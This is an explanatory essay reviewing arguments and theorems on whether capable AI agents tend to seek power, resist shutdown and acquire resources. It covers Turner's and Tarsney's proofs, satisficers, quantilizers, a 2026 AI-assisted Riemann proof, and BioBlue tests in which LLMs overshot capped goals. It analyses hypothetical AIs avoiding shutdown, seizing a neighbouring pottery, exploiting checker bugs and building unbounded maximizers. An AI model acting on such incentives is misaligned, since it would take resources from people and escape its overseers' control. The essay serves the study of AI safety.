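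Another commenter described how a person could pursue a long-term goal using an AI that doesn't have long-term goals. Every hour during a six-month project, the person could review the AI's work and rate how useful each action seemed. The AI might then aim only to take actions the reviewer would approve of, much as an employee can do each day's work well while a manager looks after the long-term plan. Together, the reviewer and the AI could steer reliably towards the six-month goal, although the AI's own aims need not extend that far. The commenter accepted that this might be less effective than training the AI on final results, and did not know how much less.

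In a review of Soares's post, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that the ability to pursue long-term goals and the appearance of wanting them go together. But he denied that this alone shows that disaster is coming, and described three ways to avoid it. An AI might want to act with integrity as well as to finish its project, and might put integrity first when the two conflicted. Training might also produce an AI that wants to finish the project but is never drawn to betraying people to do so, though Byrnes was sceptical of one proposed method, which supervises how an AI works instead of rewarding its results. Finally, people could decide not to build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own, despite the economic pressure to do so.

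An AI with integrity might consider taking a colleague's key card and reject the idea because the card isn't its own, without having to predict that taking it would turn out badly. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critique of a central argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Carlsmith likewise does not accept that a capable AI's motives must all be long-term and about outcomes. His approach to safety relies on controlling an AI's options as well as its motives, so a slightly flawed motive need not be disastrous.

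Much of the original argument still holds despite these replies. If an AI has to work out for itself how to complete a long project, something must track the outcome and revise the plan. But people may be part of that process, and it may reject plans that would work. The harder the task is to do without those plans, the more rejecting them reduces performance.

### What AI has shown in mathematics

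People used the Riemann hypothesis as an example in this debate long before Ngo did. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a scenario, which may have come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which people ask an AI to prove the hypothesis and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computing equipment, killing everyone in the process. Bostrom discussed a version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The scenario is an extreme case of the backward search, because the proof requires computation, computation requires matter, and the AI has no instruction to stop.

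On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check mathematical arguments. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after volunteers had confirmed that it established the standard statement of the hypothesis and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

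*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the most prestigious in mathematics. In October the company released 706 significant results at once.

In January 2024, Barnett and Gillen judged that the AI systems of the day were not dangerously capable. They described GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as often failing on obstacles unlike those in its training. Less than three years later, AI had helped to solve a problem at least as hard as Fermat's Last Theorem, one of their examples. Nobody knew the steps in advance, and mathematicians expected a proof to need new ideas. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that it would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

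The proof is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that a large enough search for an unknown solution leads to seizing resources whatever the subject. It also supports Ngo's guess about the Riemann hypothesis. In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) observes that superhuman research came before broad autonomy in the real world, and calls this order lucky for safety. Ngo had hoped for this order. Snider attributes it to coincidence, because AI companies were trying to develop autonomy at the same time.

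Much less follows about plans that act in the world. The steps of a proof are mathematical statements that don't require anyone to give anything up, and a computer can check a wrong step without hurting anyone. Curing cancer requires volunteers, as well as tissue samples, laboratories and money that mostly belong to other people. A search for a cure has to account for these needs, and it could find both honest and dishonest ways to meet them. A failed attempt could also waste years or lead to deaths.

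Alpöge's part in the work also limits the evidence. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), he says he discovered the proof "working with Claude". The thought experiment is about an AI that pursues the goal alone and has to secure whatever computing power it needs, whereas Alpöge worked with an AI inside a company that already has large computers. On the other hand, Claude, unlike a chess program, is a general-purpose model that can draw on a great deal of information about people and computers. The nature of mathematical proof kept the task closed, since the model itself was not confined to mathematics.

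Even a mathematical task can allow strategies that exploit something outside the mathematics. As AI began to write longer Lean proofs, Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche*, people worried that an AI might exploit a bug in the checking program instead of writing a real proof. If the target is a file that the checker accepts, exploiting a bug would meet it, and the bug may be much easier to find than a proof. Breitner, who created one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, had not seen any AI try this unless someone had explicitly asked it to. But AI had become very good at finding bugs, and there was a short spike of them in Lean's checkers in 2026. Lean's developers responded by encouraging a wider variety of checkers and building ones that were themselves formally verified.

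Yudkowsky took the proof as a warning. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including developing better AI. He compared the result to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent, which is not yet weapons-grade. Williams thinks Yudkowsky may be right, but also thinks the skills involved might not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, in which case AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

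Snider's observation about the order in which abilities have appeared so far is compatible with Yudkowsky's warning about what the methods could produce next. We can't tell from the proof how long the gap will last. Experts had trouble predicting even the mathematical progress, and Williams notes that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

How far Yudkowsky's warning applies outside mathematics depends partly on what it takes to test a solution definitively. A computer can test whether a sorting program is faster in seconds, with equipment it already has, but testing a cancer drug takes patients, money and years of work. If people arranged the trial and asked an AI only to design the drug, its search could stay mostly within chemistry. An AI that had to arrange the trial itself would need to plan how to get the money, persuade patients to take part and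 stay in operation until the results came in.

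## Does the conclusion depend on utility maximization or optimal choice?

A planner may find ways to get money or stay in operation, but whether it uses them depends on how it scores its plans. Since 2019, several researchers have tried to prove that keeping options open and staying in operation are the better choice for most goals. Their first theorems covered agents that choose optimally. Later ones covered satisficers, agents that choose partly at random, and trained agents, which shows that the tendency does not require optimal choice. But the theorems are about most of the goals an agent could have, so we can infer little from them about a steerer that already has a particular goal.

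### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models an agent and its surroundings as a Markov decision process with a finite number of states and actions. What happens next depends only on the current state, the agent's action and chance. A reward function *R* assigns each state a number, which the agent receives for every time step it spends there. Later rewards count for less, because a reward *t* steps away is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ, where the discount rate *γ* is between 0 and 1. An optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

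Suppose a robot in a corridor must either switch itself off for good or enter one of four rooms and stay there. Any five different rewards can be assigned to these five outcomes in 120 ways, one reward per outcome. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 24 of them, so it is the best choice for one assignment in five. With *k* rooms it is best for one in *k* + 1, so a robot with 99 rooms should switch itself off for only one assignment in 100.

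This calculation works for any five different numbers. Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements support it as count against it. They count each rearrangement equally, although they acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

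They define power as the average ability to do well at a range of goals:

POWER(*s*, *γ*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*, *γ*) is the total reward an optimal policy would earn from state *s*, and E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't influence the state it is already in. The fraction in front converts a total over time into an average per step.

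If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2, because the robot gets only one draw. A room where the robot can stay or move to one other room has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. The corridor leads to five resting places, so its power is 5/6, the expected value of the best of five draws.

Turner and colleagues prove two theorems that connect power with options. Suppose the robot could do everything from the workshop that it could do from the library, apart from the names of the places, and more besides. Then the workshop has at least as much power as the library for most reward functions. Choosing the workshop also tends to be optimal, provided the robot can't reach either set of options another way. It follows that, for agents that maximize their average reward over an endless future, avoiding shutdown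 is optimal for most reward functions wherever there are several other places to settle.

However, the move that leads to more power is not always the better choice. In one of their counterexamples, one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3, but the second is optimal twice as often. Similarly, suppose a railway station has trains to three towns and a bus stop has faster buses to two of them. The station lets a traveller reach more towns, but if she is equally likely to be going to any of the three, the bus stop is the better choice two times in three.

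The theorems are also about options, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. An older theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares is directly about resources, but Tarsney points out that it assumes a world divided into separate regions, with particular rules for how resources in one time step produce more in the next.

### Dropping the assumption of optimal choice

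Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a formal version of retargetability. They treat decision-making as a procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable from outcome A to a group of outcomes B if rearranging the setting turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If *n* different rearrangements do this, and no two of them ever produce the same new setting, then the settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least *n* to one.

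Their example is the video game Pac-Man, reduced to three outcomes. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can have a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table shows his chance of survival under five ways of choosing. Each column covers two of the six assignments, except the last, which gives the average.

| Way of choosing | Death worth 0 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 10 | Average |
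|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Lowest utility | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Random, strongly weighted towards higher utility | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.7% | 67% |
| Random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 67% |
| Completely random | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The average is the same in every row because two of the three outcomes involve survival, and none of these procedures favours an outcome for any reason except its utility. Even an agent that always chooses what it values least survives for most assignments, so the tendency doesn't depend on optimal choice. It doesn't come from steering either, because a completely random chooser, which isn't steering towards anything, survives just as often on average.

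The satisficer in the fourth row favours survival for two of the six assignments and is evenly divided for the other four, so it never favours death. This result depends on its choosing at random among the acceptable outcomes. A satisficer with the same standard that always chose death when death was acceptable would die under four of the six assignments. The theorem doesn't cover this second satisficer, because its choices depend on something other than utility.

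The result also depends on what the setting assigns values to. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that only one of them, climbing down a ladder, doesn't lead to death. If the setting assigns values directly to the actions, climbing down ranks first in only one in five rankings, so a procedure that picks the top action usually kills the player. If it assigns values to the eventual outcomes, most settings favour survival, because the player can reach far more outcomes by climbing down. Turner and Tadepalli find retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful.

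Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are more retargetable. An early learning algorithm called DQN explored too poorly to leave the first room of a video game under any of the reward functions they considered, so changing the reward could not send it elsewhere. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms will learn to fetch a key or a sword, depending on which earns more reward. They expect that sufficiently capable training methods would, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power in the real world.

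In their account, however, retargetability is a property of the training process, not of the power-seeking agent it produces. A system that already steers toward an outcome, like Flint's ball in its valley, need not be retargetable.

### What training leaves open

People choose what to train an AI for, so its goals are not a random draw from all possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only the goals that training fails to rule out, which are all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume that the agent learns one of these, which may differ from the reward function its designers used.

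In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. Running to the end worked whether the agent's goal was the coin or the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar imagine a trained agent in a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on into states it never visited in training. The rewards for these states had no effect on training, so swapping them turns one goal consistent with training into another. Suppose one of these goals favours shutdown, and the agent could instead reach any of *n* states and keep returning to it. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states gives a goal that favours carrying on. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has *n* counterparts that favour avoiding it, so at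 least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals consistent with training favour avoiding shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

The true share may be higher, because the model counts the reward for shutdown only once. If *γ* is 0.9, a reward of 1 per step forever is worth as much as a single reward of 10. Shutdown is then optimal only if its reward is more than ten times the per-step reward of any state where the agent could stay.

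This partly answers the objection that AI goals are not random, but it still assumes that training selects at random from the goals compatible with it. CoinRun suggests that the selection is not random. Many strange goals were compatible with the agent's training, such as reaching the end of familiar levels but standing still in unfamiliar ones, yet the agent kept doing something simple that had worked before. Krakovna and Kramar list random selection among six simplifying assumptions that they would like later work to relax or test. They also assume that the agent never experienced shutdown in training. If it had, training could have shaped the reward for shutdown, and the swap might no longer be possible.

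### Most targets and one target

These theorems describe most of the targets that a procedure could have, but a steerer has one particular target. The corridor robot goes to the library if that is its target, and switches itself off if its target is to be switched off. Adding rooms changes what most rearrangements favour, but not what the robot does in either case.

Turner and colleagues correctly note that their theorems apply to individual reward functions as well as to probability distributions. But applying a theorem to one reward function means counting its rearrangements, each of which is a different goal, so we can't infer from the count what an agent with the original goal will do.

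It is more useful when nobody knows the target. If a robot's target is equally likely to be any of the five resting places, the robot has a one in five chance of switching itself off. But that estimate depends on how somebody chose the target. If a factory sets half its robots to switch off when they finish work, the chance is at least one in two, however many rooms there are.

### When power can't rank the options

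Tarsney's theorems make fewer assumptions about the environment, but they still assume an expected utility maximizer. His result about situations that only add to the available lotteries becomes stronger when the new situation expands the set of lotteries in every direction. Whatever the agent values, it can then move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it is practically certain to choose that situation. It would also accept a small risk of disaster to get there. More money or computing power might nearly have this effect. Tarsney also extends the argument to some sets of lotteries that are larger only after relabelling the outcomes.

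In many other cases, no general measure of power can predict the choice. Suppose a restaurant will serve a guest one of ten dishes. She can either veto one dish, leaving the other nine equally likely, or make one dish three times as likely as each of the others. If she hates one dish and would be equally happy with the rest, the veto is better because it guarantees her a good meal, while the other option leaves a one in 12 chance of the dish she hates. But if she likes only one dish, making it more likely is better because it gives her a one in four chance of getting it, compared with one in nine under the veto.

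Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations can represent a convergent instrumental goal in his sense. Someone who knows only that the guest has preferences can't rank her choices by power in a way that predicts what she will do. They would also need to know something about how her preferences came about, such as whether most guests are easy or hard to please.

The problem largely disappears near absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximizer could do better than to have absolute power, whatever its goals. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of AIs with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power than of AIs in a world of many competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out some attractive alternatives.

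Even then, an agent that already expects to succeed nearly every time has little to gain from a risky attempt to acquire resources or resist shutdown. A maximizer would still make any attempt that was safe enough, but a system's record of reliably steering outcomes gives no reason to expect that it would too.

One agent can also have power in this sense without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza, each of whom would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Their power would become competitive only if they wanted different toppings and stopped deferring to each other.

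### Random desires and chance

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considers an expected utility maximizer with randomly selected desires. He finds that it is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and having more choices later. Tarsney reads him as saying that some instrumental goals are convergent, but that power is not one of them.

For example, an agent might choose between outcome A, outcome B, and a coin flip between C and D, where each outcome's value is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The coin flip is the best option about 29 per cent of the time, while A and B are each best about 35 per cent of the time. This bias against chance arises because averaging C and D makes an extremely high value less likely.

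This can conflict with the bias towards later choices. An act that leads to more choices is the first step in more plans, but it may also leave more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft of his paper, Gallow said he had no idea which bias would outweigh the other in the decision being considered.

Having more later choices can even conflict with survival. Suppose an agent can end a game safely or play a round of Russian roulette, and it faces the same choice after each round it survives, for up to ten rounds. It has 11 possible plans, since it can stop before any of the ten rounds or play them all. Ten of these plans start with roulette, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan would probably begin by risking its life. The bias against chance favors stopping, but counting the plans doesn't show how strongly.

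### Dreamland and the goals nobody has

Thorstad denies that the proofs support the prediction that AIs will disempower humanity, though he does not dispute the proofs themselves. One of his objections is that Turner and colleagues argue for a different claim. An agent that would avoid being switched off would not necessarily seize resources, let alone enough of them to take control from people. The corridor robot, for example, avoids shutdown by walking through another door, without taking anything from anyone.

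Another objection is that the argument depends on how many states each option leads to. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the corridor robot has four rooms and Dreamland has 96 states, the highest reward falls in Dreamland for 96 of every 100 reward assignments. By the reasoning that made shutdown unattractive, most agents should now want to enter Dreamland. If they would, developers could avoid the danger by building one.

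A defender can reply that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting. It would value all 96 states nearly equally, so they should count as one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but thinks it abandons the original argument. Counting similar states as one requires first deciding which states are similar, and that depends on what agents are likely to value. For example, two rooms that look different on a floor plan may be equally good places to charge a battery.

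Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but that doesn't show that he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, most rearrangements of a shutdown-seeking agent's values would favour avoiding shutdown, but its training may have made those rearranged values very unlikely.

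The best reply is that nobody yet knows how to reliably control which goals an AI learns, so counting rearrangements is a rough way to express that ignorance. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem at least restricts the rearrangements to goals that fit the training. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, so there can be reason for concern even if most goals aren't dangerous. The case for concern still requires an estimate of how likely dangerous goals are, which counting rearrangements can't provide.

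Thorstad expects capable systems to learn better values than a random draw would give them. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal is evidence that the model can recognize what people would object to, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent would do after long training to achieve results.

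Turner originally defended studying optimal agents as a useful simplification. He later described the focus on optimal policies as misleading for alignment work, and called his failure to listen to a critic on the subject a serious error. He still thinks the theorems offer some interesting insight into agents that plan with an internal utility function. A given steerer may or may not plan that way. He considers the retargetability paper more applicable to realistic training.

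### Does steering make a system a utility maximizer?

If every reliable steerer were a utility maximizer, Tarsney's and Gallow's results would at least apply to those whose goals are unknown. The usual reason to expect this is a coherence argument. Omohundro, for example, argues that an agent without a single scale of value, like the traveller circling between three cities, does worse by its own standards.

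Rohin Shah, one of Turner's co-authors on the 2019 paper, objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. Nobody would expect this robot to gather resources. Utility maximization therefore yields a prediction only if we assume something about what the utility function values, such as that it depends on outcomes and not on the robot's own movements.

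Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, defended the weaker claim that coherence arguments point to a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, even if they don't prove that every coherent agent is goal-directed. Most systems worth worrying about already favour some outcomes over others. If their choices work against one another, they can get more of what they favour by making those choices consistent. This seems plausible for an agent that can examine and change itself, but a thermostat can't respond to such a pressure. Its designer might fix the inconsistency, but only if it caused enough trouble to be worth fixing.

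The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent can avoid such losses without having a single scale. Suppose someone prefers a flat with a balcony to the same flat without one, but has no preference between either flat and a cottage. She might swap the flat with the balcony for the cottage, then swap the cottage for the flat without the balcony, and end up with something worse than she had. She can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Her preferences still don't fit a single scale, because if the cottage were worth exactly as much as the flat with the balcony, it would be worth more than the flat without one, and she has no preference between those two.

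The philosopher Adam Bales rejects the argument that advanced AI will maximize expected utility because it will avoid exploitation. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximization throughout his paper, but he is also sceptical of attempts to justify it this way.

Steering requires only a limited kind of coherence. Suppose the apple-fetching blender has circular preferences among three routes to the pantry and wastes a minute each time it switches. If it has 20 minutes to spare before noon, it can switch 20 times and still make its pulp on time. Someone who kept offering it another route could make it late, so to be robust against such a person, the blender would need a way to stop switching. A rule against switching more than ten times would be enough, and the blender's preferences could remain circular.

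Barnett and Gillen's case for danger relies on what a search for workable plans would find, not on utility maximization, so a failed coherence argument would not refute it.

Even a true maximizer might acquire very little. As with the spare parts, it will stop adding to its reserve once the drawbacks of acquiring another item outweigh the value it places on the extra chance of success.

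## Do systems that settle for good enough escape the conclusion?

A system might also stop acquiring resources because its goal, or its way of choosing, has a limit. Writers often call all such systems "bounded", but some of these limits remove the reason to acquire more and others hardly affect it.

Suppose a machine has to make 100 mugs. It has fired them, counted them with its camera, and calculated a 99.9 per cent chance that there are at least 100. It could count again, get a second camera, or rent computers to look for errors in its software. Its next step depends on its decision rule, which might contain any of six limits.

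| What is limited | The machine's rule |
|---|---|
| Target | Make the chance of having at least 100 mugs as high as possible |
| Required chance of success | Stop once that chance is at least 99 per cent |
| Search | Carry out the first plan found that has at least a 99 per cent chance |
| Period that matters | Make the chance of having 100 mugs at six this evening as high as possible |
| Effort or side effects | Make the chance as high as possible, minus a charge for work and disruption |
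| Ability | Make the chance as high as possible with a wheel, a kiln and a camera |

### How sure is sure enough?

If the target is the only thing limited, the machine keeps checking its result. Suppose half of its remaining doubt is about random miscounts and half is about a faulty camera. Recounting can raise its confidence towards 99.95 per cent but no further, because a faulty camera would mislead it every time. A second camera would remove most of the remaining doubt, and checking the software that both cameras use would remove a little more. The gains soon become minute, but under the machine's rule any gain is an improvement.

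Bostrom objects that a limited target alone doesn't give a sensible agent a point at which to stop, because the agent never becomes completely certain that it has succeeded. The objection is familiar from the example of the 32 paperclips, and he applies it to larger batches in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

A deadline rules out only actions whose benefits would come after it. The machine has no use for a factory that takes a week to build, and no reason to guard the mugs overnight. But until six o'clock it keeps looking for ways to be more certain of success, and a very fast machine could acquire a great deal in an afternoon.

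Limited ability doesn't make the machine stop either. If it has only a wheel, a kiln and a camera, it will keep recounting its mugs all night. It hasn't settled for good enough, and it might do much more if someone connected it to the internet.

The other three limits do answer Bostrom's objection. If a 99 per cent chance of success is enough, the machine has already met the standard and gains nothing from further checks. A machine with a limited search has no instruction to look for a better plan after it has carried out the one it found.

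A penalty for effort works differently, because the machine is still maximizing. Suppose each independent check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, and the machine subtracts 0.01 percentage points per check. The first check raises its confidence from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent, a gain of 0.09 points, which exceeds the penalty. The next would gain only 0.009 points, so the machine stops. If the penalty were a thousand times smaller, it would make three more checks.

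### Any plan that passes

Simon described satisficing in papers from 1955 and 1956 as a way for people with limited time and information to choose sensibly. Satisficing determines when a search stops, but not what kind of plan the search finds.

How the mug machine chooses among acceptable plans can matter a great deal. Suppose it has three plans. Firing a few extra mugs gives a 99.2 per cent chance of success, borrowing a second kiln gives 99.5 per cent, and taking over the pottery next door gives 99.9 per cent. All three meet the standard. A machine that considers the extra mugs first will fire them and stop. One that picks at random among acceptable plans, like the satisficers in Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, will take over the pottery one time in three.

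A human potter would probably never think of taking over the pottery, but a machine could start its search for a plan anywhere, including with a takeover. Bostrom pointed out that the plan most likely to succeed also meets a satisficer's standard for good enough, and it may be the plan an AI finds most easily. A rule that favours cheap plans would usually help, but it could favour stealing the clay over buying it, since stealing might be cheaper.

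The wording of the standard matters too. If the machine needs only an *expected* total of 100 mugs, it can accept a plan that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing 100,000 mugs and otherwise produces none. That plan fails 999 times in 1,000, so a machine that accepts it isn't steering robustly. Requiring a 99 per cent chance of at least 100 mugs would rule it out.

### Becoming or building a maximizer

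Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer may not remain one. His example is an agent that values every paperclip equally and is content with an expected total of nine, which it can get from a 90 per cent chance of ten. If it can rewrite its own software, it has an easy way to meet its standard, which is to turn itself into a maximizer. If *U* is the number of paperclips and E is an expected value, then:

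E(*U* | a maximizer of *U* exists) ≥ E(*U* | a satisficer of *U* exists)

The satisficer can't do better on average than the maximizer, because the maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected *U* and the satisficer sometimes doesn't. The satisficer may also find it easier to become a maximizer and plan later than to work out a detailed plan for making paperclips first.

The inequality shows that a satisficer could accept this change, but not that it would seek it. An agent that already meets its standard gains nothing by becoming a maximizer. Other satisficers have a reason to change, as in a reader's example that Armstrong added to the essay. Sally, who needs an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer, she would take the nine, so before the toss she expects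 only 8.5. A maximizer would refuse the nine to get ten, so it would expect nine before the toss. Sally can therefore meet her standard by becoming a maximizer.

Sally could get the same result without rewriting herself if she could commit in advance to refuse the nine, but then she would be behaving like a maximizer in this game.

A satisficer could also leave itself unchanged and build a maximizer to do the work. Another reader warned that such a helper might keep running after the satisficer's goal was met. A deadline doesn't solve this problem, because a machine whose goal concerns only the outcome at six o'clock has no reason to switch its helper off afterwards. A penalty for effort discourages this only if it covers the helper's work as well as the machine's own.

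Much of the danger in Armstrong's example comes from putting the limit of nine in the agent's rule of choice and not in *U*. *U* rises with every paperclip, so a maximizer of *U* has no limit. Another reader suggested putting the limit into *U* itself, so that extra paperclips add nothing. Armstrong replied that this agent is a maximizer with a bounded utility function. Bostrom's objection then applies, because the agent can always become a little surer that it has enough.

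One could combine the two limits by giving the machine a capped target and letting it stop once it is 99 per cent confident of having met it. If it then stops for good, it may do nothing while a shelf of mugs collapses. If it must instead keep its confidence above 99 per cent, it has a reason to guard the mugs. It could also, as came up in the discussion of the essay, blind itself or switch itself off, because its confidence can't fall if it receives no new information.

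### Choosing from what people might do

Quantilizers limit how unusual an agent's choices can be. Jessica Taylor proposed them in a 2016 workshop paper, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal. A quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, perhaps weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction *q*, keeping their relative weights. With *q* = 0.01, it chooses from the best 1 per cent.

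This limits expected harm even if nobody can say which actions are harmful. Suppose a person would choose a disastrous action once in 100,000 times. In the worst case, that action scores very well and falls within the best 1 per cent. The quantilizer drops the other 99 per cent and makes each remaining action 100 times as likely, so it chooses the disastrous one once in 1,000 times. In general:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

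By comparison, a maximizer would choose the disastrous action every time if it scored highest. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy that limits harm in this way.

The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. MIRI gives the example of an AI that could reduce cancer rates by making people die of something else first. If this is rare in the distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to do it, and the same applies to seizing resources. If the people in the distribution often seized resources, the guarantee would offer little protection against a quantilizer doing so too.

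The protection from quantilizing also weakens when the machine makes many choices. Suppose a harmful plan takes three unusual steps, and a person would take each with a probability of 1 per cent, and so all three once in a million times. A machine that quantilizes over whole plans with *q* = 0.01 would carry out this plan at most once in 10,000 times. But if it quantilizes separately at each step, and the harmful step always ranks in the best 1 per cent, it could take all three steps every time. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes them as more useful as a theoretical tool than as a practical design.

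### Aiming for a range

An agent can also aim for a range of results without treating any result within it as better than another. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) calls this range an aspiration set. Its example is a shopper who must buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, and spend at most one euro per piece. The agent must make its expected totals fall within the set, without combining fruit and money into a single score.

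At each step, their algorithm works out which expected totals would still be possible after each action. The agent can pick any candidate action, but if that action would take the expected total out of range, the algorithm chooses at random between it and others, with probabilities that keep the total in range. For example, suppose the mug machine needs an expected total of 100. One action would commit it to at least 130 mugs, and another would limit it to at most 80. It can take the first with 40 per cent probability and aim for 130, and otherwise take the second and aim for 80, because 0.4 × 130 + 0.6 × 80 = 100.

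This machine meets its aspiration exactly, yet it never makes 100 mugs. Dima and colleagues suggest choosing actions that reduce this kind of variation. They also describe aspirations about probabilities, which are closer to robust steering. For example, an agent might aim for at least a 99 per cent chance of having 100 mugs and at most a 1 per cent chance of damaging the pottery next door. It can meet both limits without optimizing either probability, so reliable steering doesn't require a maximizer, even when the agent plans ahead.

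The range leaves the agent some freedom, which it could use to acquire things it doesn't need. Dima and colleagues therefore propose further criteria, such as preferring actions that resemble what people usually do. Another is avoiding situations where the agent could cause widespread disorder if it malfunctioned, a potential they loosely link to power-seeking. They advise against simply optimizing these criteria, since that would bring back the extreme choices they want to avoid, and suggest choosing actions at random with a bias towards safer ones. Their guarantee assumes that the agent has an accurate model of a finite environment and never returns to an earlier state, so it doesn't directly apply to an agent acting in the real world.

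A homeostatic goal is to keep a quantity within a range, where too much is as bad as too little. Body temperature is the usual example. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta argue that such goals reduce the incentive for extreme behaviour, because an agent has nothing to gain by pushing a quantity past its range. If the mug machine had to end up with between 100 and 110 mugs, ending up with thousands would be a failure.

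But the limit applies only to the quantity in the goal. A machine that had to be as sure as possible of having between 100 and 110 mugs could still keep buying cameras to check its count. A hospital that must keep its operating theatres between 18 and 22 degrees may need a generator, even though it doesn't need extra heat. To limit the generator too, someone has to limit the reliability the hospital requires or put a price on the equipment.

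### Language models with capped goals

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small language models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, can keep to limits like these. Each model played four simple text games, with ten runs of 100 steps per game. At every step, the model received the full history, the current levels and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two whole numbers.

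In the first game, the model harvested potatoes that grew back faster if it left more of them. In the second, it kept a single bodily level near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. In the third, it did the same with two independent levels. In the fourth, it divided up to ten units per step between two goals, and each additional unit given to a goal brought a smaller reward.

Both models usually kept the single level near its target. With two levels, they often kept both near the target for a while and then drove one far above it. In one run, GPT-4o mini had pushed one level 10,984 units past its target of 100 by step 99. Each unit consumed earned one point, but beyond a margin of ten units, the model lost ten points for every unit of excess. At that step, it earned 325 points for consuming 325 units and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

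In the game with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku began one run with fairly even splits. From the eleventh step on, it gave all ten units to one goal, which finished with 1,076 units while the other had 154. The run earned about 254 points for harvesting under the game's formula, before penalties for imbalance. An even final split would have earned about 337. A hint that balance was beneficial improved the results, but even with the hint, GPT-4o mini finished one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

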